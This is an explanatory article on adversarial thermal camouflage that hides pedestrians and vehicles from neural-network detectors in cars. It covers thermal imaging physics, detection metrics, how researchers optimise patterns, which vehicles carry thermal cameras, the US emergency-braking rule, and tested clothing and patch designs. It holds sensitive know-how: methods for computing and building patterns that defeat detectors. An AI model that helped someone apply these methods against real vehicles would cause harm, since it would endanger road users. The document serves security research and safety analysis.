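# Adversarial thermal camouflage against pedestrian and vehicle detection in autonomous driving

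## How a thermal camera finds people and cars, and how a pattern can hide them

Adversarial thermal camouflage uses computed patterns of warmer and cooler patches to stop software from recognising a person or vehicle in a thermal camera's image. The patterns appear on clothing, on a car's bodywork or on a board that someone carries. They exploit a weakness of neural networks, the trained statistical models that now do most image recognition. A deliberately calculated change to an input can make a network return a badly wrong answer with high confidence. Researchers call the altered input an adversarial example, and they have mostly studied such examples in ordinary colour photographs. Research on thermal images is more recent. When Zhu, Hu and colleagues reviewed earlier work in *Infrared Invisible Clothing* (2022), they knew of only one physical attack on a thermal pedestrian detector, which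 used a board of small light bulbs.

The subject matters for self-driving vehicles because their developers have begun to fit thermal cameras for darkness and bad weather, where colour cameras do poorly. It also interests armies. *AdvDyn* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), most of whose authors are at China's National University of Defense Technology, presents its pattern as a way to protect military equipment.

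### What the camera records

Every object warmer than absolute zero gives off electromagnetic radiation. At everyday temperatures most of it is infrared, with a peak near 10 micrometres, and a thermal camera records the band from about 8 to 14 micrometres. Li, Moreau and Ibanez-Guzman (2022), in *Emergent Visual Sensors for Autonomous Vehicles*, describe the usual sensor, a microbolometer. Each pixel has a tiny absorbing layer that warms slightly when radiation falls on it, changing an electrical resistance that a circuit underneath reads. The camera works without a lamp or daylight. A pedestrian on a cold street at midnight appears as a bright figure because skin and clothing radiate more than asphalt.

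A thermal image has one channel, brightness, and no colour. *The Heat is On* (Bhupathiraju, Xie and colleagues, 2026) reports that automotive thermal cameras produce raw values of 14 or 16 bits per pixel, then correct them for drift, stretch the contrast and usually reduce them to 8 bits, or 256 shades of grey. Manufacturers make the lenses from materials such as germanium because ordinary glass blocks long-wave infrared.

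The word "infrared" also covers near-infrared cameras, which work differently from thermal cameras. Near-infrared light, at 0.7 to 1.4 micrometres, lies just beyond visible red, and objects at everyday temperatures emit almost none of it. A near-infrared camera therefore needs the sun or a lamp and records reflected light, as a colour camera does. Ordinary silicon camera chips also respond to near-infrared light unless the maker adds a filter. In *Targeted Physical Evasion Attacks in the Near-Infrared Domain* (2026), Zimmer, Lachnit and colleagues exploited this by projecting patterns invisible to people onto traffic signs, which made recognition software misread the signs with success rates of up to 100 per cent. A thermal camera would have recorded none of that light. A printed colour pattern doesn't show up in a thermal image either, except where its inks differ in temperature or in how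 well they radiate.

A surface's emissivity, written ε, is the ratio, from 0 to 1, of the radiation it emits to what an ideal radiator (a "black body") would emit at the same temperature. *A Review of Infrared Thermography for Delamination Detection on Infrastructures and Buildings* (Tomita and Chew, 2022) gives values between 0.70 and 0.95 for concrete, plaster and general paint. Metals can be far lower. *Infrared Adversarial Car Stickers* (Zhu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) gives about 0.1 for aluminium and about 0.8 for the surface of a car. An opaque surface reflects a fraction 1 − ε of the radiation that reaches it, so bare metal acts as a mirror in the thermal band, and a camera pointed at it receives mainly radiation from whatever the metal faces.

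Emission and reflection together give the radiation that leaves a surface:

M = εσT⁴ + (1−ε)σT_env⁴

Here M is the power leaving each square metre of the surface, T is the surface's temperature and T_env is the temperature of its surroundings, both in kelvin (degrees Celsius plus 273.15). σ is the Stefan–Boltzmann constant, 5.67 × 10⁻⁸ watts per square metre per kelvin to the fourth power. The fuller equation in Tomita and Chew also accounts for the air, which absorbs some of the radiation on its way to the camera and emits some of its own. Both effects are small over short distances in clear air.

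An ideal radiator emits 545.2 watts per square metre at 40 °C and 418.7 at 20 °C. If a car panel at 40 °C has an emissivity of 0.8 and its surroundings are at 20 °C, its emitted and reflected radiation add up to 0.8 × 545.2 + 0.2 × 418.7, or about 520 watts per square metre. An ideal radiator would emit that much at about 36 °C, which is the panel's apparent temperature, the temperature a camera infers from the radiation alone. If the emissivity is 0.1, the total falls to about 431 watts per square metre and the apparent temperature to about 22 °C, 14 degrees lower, although the panel is still at 40 °C.

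The formula counts radiation of all wavelengths, while the camera receives only its own band, which carries a little over a third of the total for objects near room temperature. Using the formula causes little error in this example. *Dual Band Thermal Videography* (Narayanan, Ramanagopal and Narasimhan, 2025) starts from Planck's law, which gives the radiation at each wavelength, and notes that a thermal camera's response is nearly linear for small temperature differences around ambient conditions. With a linear response, the apparent temperature is a weighted average: 0.8 × 40 + 0.2 × 20 = 36, and 0.1 × 40 + 0.9 × 20 = 22. According to the same paper, the emissivity of real materials can vary even within the camera's band, so a single value of ε is also an approximation.

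Outdoors, the surroundings include the sky, which can be much colder than the air at street level. *Refining Atmosphere Profiles for Aerial Target Detection Models* (Grimming, Leslie and colleagues, 2021) reports that on a clear, dry day, a long-wave camera pointed 15 degrees above the horizon reads the sky as about −40 °C. Putting that temperature into the formula shows how differently paint and metal respond.

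| Emissivity of a panel at 40 °C | Apparent temperature, surroundings at 20 °C | Apparent temperature, reflecting only sky at −40 °C |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 (paint) | about 36 °C | about 29 °C |
| 0.1 (bare metal) | about 22 °C | about −28 °C |

Few panels reflect only the sky. A car door also reflects the road, buildings and other cars, so a real metal surface outdoors would usually read between the two figures in the bottom row. Laboratory measurements also show low-emissivity surfaces reading colder than they are. *Implementing of infrared camouflage with thermal management* reports that a low-emissivity sample in front of a 20 °C background read 25.6 °C when heated to 45 °C and 31.7 °C when heated to 60 °C. By the formula above, those readings correspond to an emissivity of 0.2 to 0.25.

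### From an image to boxes and scores

A detector is a neural network that takes the grey image as an array of numbers and returns a list of boxes. Its early layers respond to edges and blobs, and its later layers respond to larger arrangements of these, such as a round warm patch above a broader one. For each candidate object, the network outputs the coordinates of a box, a score for whether the box contains an object, and a probability for each class, such as person or car. Three families of detector recur in this research. YOLO detectors locate and classify objects in one pass, Faster R-CNN first proposes regions and then classifies them, and transformer-based detectors, such as Deformable DETR, relate distant parts of the image to one another.

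The network learns to recognise people and cars from labelled images rather than from a written rule that a warm upright shape is a person. Developers usually train it first on colour photographs, which are plentiful, and then fine-tune it on thermal ones, as Bhupathiraju and colleagues explain. For their car study, Zhu, Liu and colleagues fine-tuned Faster R-CNN on a public set of 10,228 thermal images from the streets and highways of Santa Barbara. It scored 0.92 out of 1 for cars on images held back for testing. These detectors work well on ordinary scenes, but they rely on learned correlations between grey values and labels. A computed pattern can break those correlations while leaving the object obvious to a human viewer.

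Researchers still disagree about why networks are so easy to fool in this way, according to *Physical Adversarial Attacks For Camera-based Smart Systems* (Guesmi, Hanif and colleagues, 2023), a survey of 94 attacks. One explanation is that networks behave almost linearly, so many small changes that push the output the same way add up. In the survey's example, shifting every input value by 0.5 in the right direction raises the probability of a class from 12 to 82 per cent. Another explanation is that the training data cover too few of the forms an object can take.

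An engineer sets a confidence threshold, and the software discards every box that scores below it. A low threshold catches more pedestrians but also produces more false detections. Testers count a remaining box as correct if it overlaps enough with the true box, which a person has drawn by hand. They measure overlap as the area the two boxes share divided by the total area they cover together, which gives 1 for a perfect match and 0 for boxes that do not touch. The usual requirement is at least 0.5, which two boxes of equal size meet even when one sits a third of its width to the side of the other.

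Average precision measures the detector across all thresholds. Precision is the share of the detector's boxes that are correct, and recall is the share of real objects that it finds. Lowering the threshold raises recall and usually lowers precision. Average precision is the area under the curve of precision plotted against recall as the threshold varies, and it ranges from 0 to 1. Mean average precision is the mean over all object classes, and both missed and false detections lower it.

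Attack success rate is narrower. It is the share of test images in which the attack has its intended effect. For an attack meant to hide a car, that is the share of cars for which the detector returns no acceptable box, and Zhu, Liu and colleagues set the limits at a confidence of 0.6 and an overlap of 0.5. (For an attack meant to create a phantom obstacle, success means that a box does appear.)

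The same attack can score very differently on the two measures. Suppose a pattern lowers the scores of a hundred pedestrians from 0.9 to 0.5, and the detector makes no false detections. At a threshold of 0.6, the detector misses every pedestrian, so the attack success rate is 100 per cent. Average precision does not change, because a lower threshold would recover all hundred without a false detection. Chen and colleagues report a success rate of 95.59 per cent and a fall in average precision of 60.51 per cent for their pattern in simulation. It would be a mistake to rank one study's success rate against another's fall in average precision.

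Success rates also need to be compared with how often a detector misses objects when there is no attack, which varies a good deal. In the car study's simulations, Faster R-CNN missed an unmodified car 2.1 per cent of the time and YOLOv3 missed it 25.15 per cent of the time. A success rate of 30 per cent would therefore be far above the baseline for Faster R-CNN but only slightly above it for YOLOv3. *Infrared Invisible Clothing* reports the drop in average precision and treats the detector's output on unaltered images as the truth, so the starting value is 100 per cent by construction. The drop measures how far the pattern changed the detector's behaviour, and leaves out people the detector would have missed anyway.

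### How researchers compute a pattern

A hiding attack succeeds when the detector's score for the target falls below the confidence threshold. Zhu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Physical Adversarial Clothing Evades Visible-Thermal Detectors via Non-Overlapping RGB-T Pattern*, state the goal in just this form: with the pattern in place, the score must be less than some value q. To get there, researchers treat the pattern as a set of adjustable numbers and search for the values that make the score as small as possible. In its general form the problem is to choose the pattern p that minimises

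L(p) = (1/N) Σᵢ E_t [ s( t(xᵢ, p) ) ]

The sum runs over N training images xᵢ, each showing a different person, car or scene. The function t pastes the pattern into the image and applies a random change of angle, distance, brightness or noise. The detector's score for the target is s, and E_t is the average over many of these random changes. A computer calculates how to change each part of the pattern to lower L, makes a small adjustment and repeats this many times.

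This averaging makes a physical attack possible. A pattern computed for one image can depend on the exact alignment of its pixels, and it may stop working when the target takes a single step. Lowering the average over thousands of views keeps only the features that still work when the view changes. Researchers call this technique expectation over transformation. The transformations depend on the target. For clothing, Zhu, Hu and colleagues included the irregular stretching of cloth. The car study rendered a three-dimensional thermal model of a car from many directions and added random errors to represent imprecise manufacture. Averaging over many targets also gives a universal pattern, which does not need recomputing for each new image. Zhu, Liu and colleagues ran the published code for two earlier attacks on model cars and found that both had to optimise a new pattern for every image.

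Simulation does not capture everything that affects a physical pattern. Chen and colleagues' pattern achieved its 95.59 per cent success rate on digital images, but fixed versions averaged 76.55 per cent when they were built and photographed from various angles and distances. Such gaps arise partly because a computer can give each pixel any shade of grey, while a physical thermal pattern usually has only two or three levels. Researchers therefore search over continuous values and push them towards the few available levels as the search proceeds.

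The result also depends on how much the attacker knows about the detector. In a white-box attack, the attacker has the network's structure and internal parameters, and can calculate how a change in the pattern will change the score. In a black-box attack, the attacker lacks this access but may still be able to submit images, observe the answers, and improve the pattern by trial and error. Alternatively, the attacker can compute the pattern on their own detector and hope that it also works on the target. A pattern that does so is said to transfer, and Guesmi and colleagues class this separately as a "grey-box" attack.

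Transfer is the most important measure for road vehicles, because an outsider is unlikely to have the parameters of a carmaker's detector. Researchers commonly test transfer by computing a pattern with full access to one detector and then running it, unchanged, against others. To improve transfer, they often minimise the summed scores of several detectors, which favours patterns that exploit shared weaknesses.

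### Blending in, and breaking recognition

Traditional thermal camouflage, which armies tried long before neural networks processed thermal images, aims to give an object the same apparent temperature as its background. Sansone, Loffredo and colleagues (2024), in *Recent Advances in Graphene Adaptive Thermal Camouflage Devices*, divide the methods into lowering a surface's emissivity and controlling its temperature, for instance with insulation or active cooling. The aim is to reduce contrast, which *Cross‐scale Material‐Structure Synergy for 2D Metamaterials* defines as the difference between the radiation of target and background, divided by that of the background. For the car panel in 20 °C surroundings, contrast falls from 24 per cent at an emissivity of 0.8 to 3 per cent at 0.1.

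This kind of camouflage works against human observers as well as software, but it is hard to maintain. A fixed coating matches only one background temperature, so the object stands out once it moves or the weather changes. People are even harder to conceal because their breathing keeps releasing heat.

An adversarial pattern is meant to disturb the features the detector relies on. It does not have to match anything and can be full of contrast, so someone watching the thermal image would probably notice it at once. *Infrared Invisible Clothing* compared the two approaches in simulations on the detector YOLOv3. A blank patch, representing complete insulation of the covered area, lowered average precision by 30.1 per cent. A computed pattern of small squares lowered it by 87.7 per cent, and randomly arranged squares lowered it by 57.9 per cent. Breaking up the target's outline with random squares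 therefore achieved about two-thirds of the computed pattern's effect. A study that compares its pattern only with plain clothing or a bare car will overstate what the computation contributes.

A physical thermal pattern needs some areas that radiate more than others, and there are three ways to create them.

One method is to heat or cool parts of the surface, as the early bulb board did. *Can Autonomous Vehicles Keep Their Cool?* (Aaryan and Zhou, 2026) reports that the board lowered the average precision of YOLOv3 by 34.5 per cent in recorded video, and also describes wearable patterns of hot and cold patches. Electrically heated clothing is a later variant. In *Thermally Activated Dual-Modal Adversarial Clothing against AI Surveillance Systems* (2025), a thermal detector's confidence score for the wearer was 0.84 with the heating off and less than 0.4 with it on. However, Chen and colleagues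 point out that heat blurs the edges of a pattern as it spreads and leaks into the air, and that the power supply soon runs down.

*CDUPatch* (2025) uses sunlight to heat its pattern. Dark colours absorb more sunlight than light ones, about 90 per cent for black against 20 per cent for white. *CDUPatch* argues that the effect persists under cloud because some solar radiation still gets through. At night there is no sunlight, and the paper's equation then gives every colour the temperature of the air. This seriously limits an attack on a sensor used mainly after dark.

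An insulating patch on a warm body holds heat in, so its outer face stays closer to air temperature and looks dark in the image. In *Physically Adversarial Infrared Patches with Learnable Shapes and Locations* (2023), the covered area appeared almost uniformly grey, so the researchers could optimise only the patch's outline and position.

The remaining method is to change a surface's emissivity without changing its temperature. Radiation rises with the fourth power of temperature but only in proportion to emissivity, which is why Zhu, Hu and colleagues chose insulation instead in 2022. However, emissivity can vary over a much wider range. Cooling the painted panel in the example from 40 to 20 °C would cut the radiation leaving it by 19 per cent, while lowering its emissivity from 0.8 to 0.1 would cut it by 17 per cent. The pattern's edges also stay sharp because it does not depend on a flow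 of heat. Later work has altered emissivity with thin metal films on cars and clothing and, in the case of Chen and colleagues, with materials whose emissivity changes under a voltage.

Huang, Nie and colleagues (2026), in *MEC-Patch*, claim a further advantage. A change in temperature, they argue, scales the emission of every material alike, so an emissivity pattern should keep its relative contrast in any weather. They reach this result by leaving out the reflected term, on the grounds that a vehicle is normally warmer than its surroundings and that its own emission dominates. For paint this is reasonable. For bare metal it fails badly: in the example with surroundings at 20 °C, reflection supplies 87 per cent of what leaves the panel at an emissivity of 0.1, and without it the formula would give an apparent temperature of −97 °C. With reflection included, two materials at the same temperature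 differ by

M₁ − M₂ = (ε₁ − ε₂)σ(T⁴ − T_env⁴)

An emissivity pattern is therefore strongest on a hot car under a clear sky. It fades as the car cools and disappears once the car reaches the temperature of everything around it.

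## Which vehicles carry thermal cameras and what they use them for

Most cars that brake automatically for pedestrians detect them with a visible-light camera, often paired with radar. Most driverless cars add lidar, which measures distance by timing the reflections of laser pulses. Few vehicles also carry a thermal camera. A thermal pattern has no effect on a car without one, so how much these attacks matter on the road depends on who fits the cameras and how heavily their vehicles rely on them.

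### Why makers add thermal cameras

Vehicles carry thermal cameras mainly to detect pedestrians at night. Roughly three-quarters of pedestrian deaths in the United States happen in the dark, according to federal crash statistics. David Harkey, president of the insurer-funded Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), said the institute's research had found that existing pedestrian braking systems "weren't performing well in the dark" (Carrier Management, 2024).

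In preliminary tests, the braking systems of model-year 2025 vehicles still had trouble avoiding contact consistently at high speed and in low light. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator, reported the results in a press release of 24 November 2026, *Trump's Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years*. Neither finding measures what a thermal camera would add. That would require testing the same car on the same dark road with the camera on and then off.

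The argument for thermal cameras therefore rests mostly on the known weaknesses of the other sensors. A visible camera needs light, and at night much of it comes from the car's own headlights. Oncoming high beams, or the sudden brightness at the end of a tunnel, can wash out its picture. Lidar supplies its own light and works in complete darkness, but fog, smoke and dust scatter its beams and shorten its range. This account of cameras and lidar comes from Gasgoo's *Didi & Raytron Advance Thermal Imaging for Next-Gen Robotaxis in 2026* (2026), an article written by Raytron, a Chinese maker of thermal cameras. Radar works in any light and in most weather and measures speed directly, but its coarse picture makes it harder to tell a person from other small objects at the roadside.

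Developers keep reducing these weaknesses. Waymo (2026) claims that the new cameras in its sixth-generation driverless system can pick out detail in deep shadow while high beams shine straight at them. The cameras have built-in cleaning systems for rain, grime and ice. Waymo has also reworked its lidar to detect objects better through heavy road spray, and it relies on lidar and radar where weather limits a camera's view. Raytron, which sells a remedy for these problems, has an incentive to present them as severe, and Waymo has an incentive to say it has solved them.

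A thermal camera helps detect pedestrians at night, whatever colour they are wearing, but it cannot show the colour of a traffic light. On a hot afternoon, when the road is about as warm as skin and clothing, a pedestrian stands out much less than on a cold night. Pixel readings also drift as the sensor warms and cools, so the camera has to recalibrate regularly. Older models froze the picture during recalibration, but Raytron's camera avoids the pause by making the correction in software, without a shutter.

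Thermal images are also much less detailed than visible ones. Raytron's automotive camera has 640 × 512 pixels, about a third of a million, while Waymo's new visible camera has 17 million. Raytron gives a range of up to 300 metres for detecting pedestrians and cyclists. If the lens covered 30 degrees horizontally, an adult would be about 7 pixels tall at 300 metres and 21 at 100 metres. Seven pixels may be enough to show that something warm is ahead, but they show very little of its shape, which makes it hard for a detector to identify. A narrower lens would put more pixels on the pedestrian but cover less of the road.

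In the same article, Zhang Bo, chief executive of the autonomous-driving arm of the Chinese ride-hailing company DiDi, describes a road test in Yizhuang, a district of Beijing, where a drunk person was lying beside a dimly lit road. The visible-light cameras missed the person and the lidar returned only a few ambiguous points. The thermal camera detected the person's heat at 100 metres, and the car slowed down safely. At 60 km/h a car takes six seconds to cover that distance, which is enough time to stop. A single incident, told by a customer in a supplier's article, cannot show how often thermal cameras make the difference, and Zhang himself says such risks occur once in ten million miles. But it is an example of a situation in which a thermal camera might be the only sensor with a clear view of a person.

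### Which vehicles have them

Bhupathiraju and colleagues list four companies or programmes that have put thermal cameras into driverless vehicles: Zoox, Nuro, Adastec and Waymo Via, Waymo's former trucking programme. Their references for the list date from 2020 to 2025, so some of these developers may have changed their sensors since. They also cite tests by Plus, a developer of driverless lorries, and a night-vision system in the Cadillac Escalade.

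Zoox, owned by Amazon, has the best-documented thermal cameras of the four. The American manufacturer FLIR confirmed in 2020 that it would supply them. Clayton explained in *FLIR to Provide Thermal Imaging Cameras for Zoox Robotaxi* that the cameras were meant to provide redundancy by detecting and classifying objects in difficult light, alongside radar, lidar and visible-light cameras. Later accounts by NVIDIA, whose processors run the vehicle, and by The Robot Report both list long-wave infrared among its sensors.

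Driving Vision News' more recent *Zoox Details 360° Vision System for Robotaxis* (2026), published in May, mentions lidar, radar and cameras but not thermal cameras. It describes identical sensor pods at the vehicle's four corners, arranged so that at least two pods cover every area around it. A month later, however, Alvarez (2026) reported that an updated version of the robotaxi had kept its 40 sensors, including the infrared ones. Zoox has therefore most likely kept its thermal cameras, and the May article probably grouped them with the other cameras. The robotaxi has no steering wheel or pedals, and Zoox began charging passengers for rides in Las Vegas in August, according to Axios' *How Zoox decided its robotaxi was safe* (2026).

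DiDi's R2, a newer robotaxi developed with the carmaker GAC Aion for mass production, has 33 sensors, including a Raytron thermal camera. The evidence again comes from Raytron's own article. A supplier may well exaggerate how much its camera achieves, but it is unlikely to lie about a named customer's vehicle having one.

| Vehicle | Thermal camera | Latest evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Zoox robotaxi | Yes | Alvarez, June 2026 |
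| DiDi R2 robotaxi | Yes | Raytron's article in Gasgoo, October 2026 |
| Adastec driverless bus | Chosen for the platform | Company announcement, 2025 |
| Nuro delivery vehicle | Yes, in 2022 | Company page, 2022 |
| Waymo Via lorry | Yes, in 2021 | Company page, 2021 |
| Plus driverless lorry | Under test in 2021 | Company announcement, 2021 |
| Cadillac Escalade | Yes, for night vision | Supplier's announcement, 2021 |
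| Waymo robotaxi, sixth generation | None listed | Waymo, February 2026 |
| Tesla Robotaxi | No | Fortune, August 2025 |

The older entries in the table show what companies once fitted or tried, which may differ from what they use today. Waymo put its trucking work on hold in 2023, so the sensors on its lorries are weak evidence of what its cars carry now. Waymo (2024) listed the sixth-generation robotaxi's full sensor set as 13 cameras, 4 lidars and 6 radars, plus microphones for detecting sirens. Neither that list nor the company's 2026 description mentions a thermal camera.

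Tesla uses even fewer kinds of sensor. Fortune (2025) reported that the company's driver-assistance software and Robotaxi service use only video cameras. Its chief executive, Elon Musk, has dismissed lidar as expensive and unnecessary.

By February 2026, Waymo's vehicles had driven nearly 200 million miles without a human driver, and Waymo says it is the only company running a driverless service on that scale. Neither its current robotaxi nor Tesla's has a thermal camera, so a thermal pattern would have no effect on them. Of the robotaxis in the table, only Zoox's and DiDi's have thermal cameras that such a pattern could target.

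FLIR, now Teledyne FLIR, supplies thermal cameras to Zoox, won the Adastec order and worked with Plus on its tests. Bhupathiraju and colleagues cite an estimate that FLIR and BAE Systems together hold about 42 per cent of the automotive thermal imaging market. A weakness in a widely used camera could therefore affect vehicles from several makers. However, adversarial patterns mainly exploit the detector, and developers can train very different detectors on images from the same camera.

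### Display, automatic braking and driverless control

**A night-vision display** shows the driver a thermal picture of the road ahead, and software may add a box around a pedestrian or sound a warning. The Escalade has this kind of system. A computed pattern that defeats the detector would remove the box and the warning, but the driver might still see the person on the display or through the windscreen.

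A driver who has come to expect the warning may look at the screen less often, so a missed warning could still leave a pedestrian unnoticed. For systems with a display, traditional thermal camouflage is a greater threat than a computed pattern because it can hide the person from the driver as well as the detector.

**Automatic emergency braking** is a driver-assistance system that brakes without waiting for the driver. Companies such as Seek Thermal and Owl Autonomous Imaging market thermal cameras for driver-assistance systems. What an attacker can achieve depends on the rule the system uses to decide from its sensor data when to brake.

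Suppose that on a dark road a visible camera detects 60 of every 100 pedestrians, a thermal camera detects 90, and the two miss people independently. A car that brakes when either camera detects someone will brake for 96. If all 100 wore a pattern that always defeated the thermal camera, the car would still brake for 60, the same number as with no thermal camera. A car that brakes only when both cameras detect someone will brake for 54 people without the pattern, 6 fewer than with the visible camera alone, and for none if they all wear it.

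Engineers may still want some agreement between sensors, because needless emergency braking can cause a rear-end collision. In its November 2026 proposal, NHTSA asked for data on false activations and on the risks of unexpected braking. A maker could compromise between the two rules, for example by letting a very confident thermal detection trigger the brakes alone but requiring confirmation of a weaker one. An attack that merely lowered the thermal detector's score would then matter more on nights when the visible camera also provided little information.

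A driverless vehicle has more sensors than a car with a driver, but no driver to notice a mistake. Its software combines data from the thermal camera and the other sensors, tracks each object over time and plans the vehicle's path. A pattern of warm and cool patches leaves the wearer's shape almost unchanged, so lidar should still measure a solid object of human size. On a clear night, hiding a pedestrian a short distance ahead from the thermal camera alone should do little to stop the vehicle from detecting them.

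A pattern that hid someone from the thermal camera would do much more harm in a case like the one in Yizhuang, where the thermal camera gave the only clear signal because the visible cameras were blind and the lidar had only a few points. Aaryan and Zhou argue that driverless systems often give thermal detections more weight when the colour camera sees little, so a deceptive thermal image can dominate the combined decision at night or in glare. The attack studies they cite tested thermal cameras and detectors but did not examine how Zoox or DiDi weight their sensors. A developer can also design the software to use a faint lidar return even when the thermal camera shows nothing, and such cross-checks are among the main defences against thermal attacks.

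Whether adding a thermal camera creates a new risk also depends on the attacker's aim. An attack that creates a phantom pedestrian through the thermal camera can make the vehicle brake for nothing, which could not happen without the camera. A pattern that hides a person from the camera at worst leaves the vehicle no safer than one without it, unless the maker has relied on the camera to weaken another safeguard, for instance by requiring thermal confirmation or fitting a cheaper lidar.

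### The American rule on braking in the dark

Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standard 127 could bring thermal cameras into many more ordinary cars. The rule, which NHTSA issued in 2024, requires automatic emergency braking, including braking for pedestrians, on new passenger cars and light trucks of up to 10,000 pounds (about 4,500 kilograms). According to AftermarketNews' *NHTSA Issues New Standard for Automatic Emergency Braking*, a car must be able to stop without touching a vehicle ahead at up to 62 miles an hour (100 km/h), and it must detect pedestrians in both daylight and darkness. The brakes must also act when a collision is imminent at speeds of up to 90 miles an hour for a vehicle ahead and 45 for a pedestrian, according to Perez (2026) in *Feds Want to Delay Critical Automatic Emergency Braking Tech in New Cars*.

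Nearly every new car in the country has some form of automatic braking. IIHS's *Automakers meet final goal of automatic braking commitment* (2026) reports that all 20 manufacturers in a voluntary agreement have fitted it to nearly all their vehicles of up to 10,000 pounds. The dispute over the federal standard is therefore about how well the systems must work, particularly at high speed and at night.

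Carmakers petitioned NHTSA to change the rule. In November 2024 the agency clarified its requirements for collision warnings and corrected an error in the test in which a pedestrian steps out from behind an obstruction, but it rejected the other requests (Federal Register, 2024). The carmakers' trade association challenged the rule in a federal appeals court in January 2025. Three days later the incoming Trump administration ordered agencies to review recent rules, and in February the court agreed to put the case on hold. The law firm Nelson Mullins noted in spring 2026 that the case was still on hold and that the original deadline of September 2029 still applied.

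On 24 November 2026 NHTSA proposed delaying that deadline by two years, to 1 September 2031 for major carmakers and to 1 September 2032 for small manufacturers and companies that complete or alter vehicles. The 2029 deadline stands until NHTSA issues a final rule, although the press release's headline describes the extension as if it were final. The public has 60 days to comment after the proposal is published in the Federal Register. The proposal would also clarify how far test speeds may vary and set out how to check that a braking system can detect its own malfunctions and warn the driver.

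NHTSA's administrator, Jonathan Morrison, justified the delay by saying the technology "has not progressed as much as expected". In its *Statement on NHTSA Decision to Extend Compliance Deadline for AEB Rule* (2026), Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety, which campaigns for stricter safety rules, calls the delay unnecessary and dangerous to everyone on the road. The group also finds the decision hard to reconcile with the government's efforts to speed up the deployment of driverless cars, which also use automatic braking.

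Carmakers can probably meet the standard without thermal cameras, though many of their present systems would fail. The rule sets results and leaves the choice of sensors to them. Its night-time pedestrian tests take place with the car's headlights on, so a visible camera has some light to work with. At 45 miles an hour a car travels 20 metres a second. Allowing half a second for detection and a firm deceleration of 7 metres per second squared, it needs about 39 metres to stop:

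0.5 × 20.1 + 20.1² / (2 × 7) ≈ 39 metres

That is close to the distance at which low-beam headlights show a darkly dressed pedestrian clearly. Better headlamps, more sensitive visible cameras and improved software could provide the extra margin. On a wet road, with a deceleration of 4 metres per second squared, the same car would need about 61 metres, and a sensor that detects pedestrians beyond the reach of the headlights would be much more useful. So a car that passes a dry-track test without a thermal camera could still benefit from one on a wet night.

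NHTSA attributes the slow progress to high speeds and low light, and its announcement does not mention thermal cameras as a remedy. The proposed delay also gives carmakers two more years to improve the sensors they already use. If some carmakers do choose thermal cameras, most of those cameras will probably be used for automatic braking in ordinary cars. The effect of a successful camouflage pattern would then depend on the rule that connects the cameras to the brakes. Under some rules the car would lose only the added benefit of the thermal camera, while under others it would not brake automatically at all.

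Driverless vehicles face less outside scrutiny of this kind. The United States has no federal performance standard for them, Axios reports, so the developer largely decides when a vehicle is safe enough to run without a driver. Zoox and its competitors can choose how much their vehicles rely on thermal cameras.

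## Clothing that hides a pedestrian from thermal detectors

Since 2021, researchers have hidden people from thermal detectors with light bulbs, warming and cooling pastes, insulating patches and whole garments. Xiaopei Zhu and colleagues at Tsinghua University in Beijing made several of the best-known designs, so much of the evidence comes from one group testing its own work. Their experiments usually include good controls, such as comparing a computed pattern with a random arrangement of the same material and, in one case, with clothing that insulates the wearer completely.

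### Bulbs, pastes and patches

The first attack used a hand-held board of small bulbs, which appear in a thermal image as soft white spots. In *Fooling thermal infrared pedestrian detectors in real world using small bulbs*, Zhu, Li and colleagues (2021) filmed volunteers walking the same path with the bulb board, with a blank board of the same size and with no board. The 20 videos covered distances of 3 to 15 metres and angles of up to 45 degrees from the front. The bulbs lowered the average precision of the detector YOLOv3 by 34.48 per cent. The blank board lowered it by 14.91 per cent, so covering part of the body produced more than two-fifths of the effect.

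Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *HOTCOLD Block*, used warming and cooling pastes, which appear in thermal images as plain light or dark blocks. The blocks have no texture to adjust, so the researchers computed only their size, shape and position. In the main simulation, these blocks reduced the average precision of YOLOv5 from 94.8 to 43.0 per cent, while blocks placed at random without overlaps reduced it only to 74.7 per cent. The advantage of computed placement almost disappeared when the blocks covered much more of the body. At the heaviest coverage tested, computed placement had a success rate of 89.9 per cent and random placement 88.4 per cent.

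*Physically Adversarial Infrared Patches with Learnable Shapes and Locations* tested the effects of a patch's shape and position separately. An insulating patch with a computed shape in a computed position succeeded in 93.60 per cent of simulated trials. The rate fell to 59.68 per cent with the computed shape in random positions, and to 54.16 per cent with ordinary shapes, such as squares and triangles, in the computed position. When neither was computed, the rate was zero. The researchers used only images in which the detector had found the person with high confidence, so these rates exclude people who were already hard to detect. They computed each patch for a particular pedestrian, whereas later work such as *Thermal Topology Collapse* (2026) aims for a universal pattern.

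### The aerogel clothing of 2022

All three designs worked mainly from the front, because a patch on the chest disappears from view when the wearer turns. In *Infrared Invisible Clothing*, Zhu and colleagues addressed this by covering a whole garment with a pattern of squares that resembles a QR code. They made the dark squares from aerogel, a very light, porous insulator.

A garment starts as flat cloth. A tailor cuts pieces from the cloth and sews them together, and a camera then sees only the part that faces it. The researchers could not know in advance which part that would be, so they computed one basic tile and repeated it in both directions, like wallpaper. For a tile of width w and height h, the brightness p at any point satisfies

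p(x + w, y) = p(x, y) and p(x, y + h) = p(x, y)

Because the pattern repeats, a piece of cloth the size of one tile contains every part of it, wherever the tailor cuts. If the tile's columns run A, B, C, D, a piece that starts in the middle of the tile has columns C, D, A, B, with D still next to A as on the rest of the cloth. During the search, the computer cropped the repeating pattern at random so that the tile would work from any starting point.

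Folds stretch some squares, squash others and hide a few, so the researchers also deformed the cropped pattern at random. The repetition helps here too, because if a fold hides one copy of a feature, another is probably visible nearby.

The team then made the clothing and compared it with three other garments. Ordinary clothing lowered the average precision of YOLOv3 by 4.0 per cent. Fully insulated clothing lowered it by 22.8 per cent, clothing with randomly arranged squares by 28.3 per cent and clothing with the computed pattern by 64.6 per cent.

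The patterned garment had nearly three times the effect of the most informative control, a fully insulated garment, even though the pattern left some areas bare and so blocked less heat. Removing the wearer's heat from the image therefore does not explain how the clothing works. Breaking up the warm surface is not enough either, since the computed arrangement of squares had more than twice the effect of a random one.

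A likely reason is that full insulation leaves much of the human shape intact. The torso turns dark, but the head, hands and legs stay warm in their usual positions around it, and the detector has learned to recognise such arrangements. The computed pattern adds edges and blobs that conflict with them.

In simulation, the random squares used as a control had about two-thirds of the computed pattern's effect, but on real clothing they had only 44 per cent of it. Unlike the random pattern, the computed one had already held up under thousands of simulated crops and distortions, which may be why the random pattern lost more of its effect when the team turned it into a garment.

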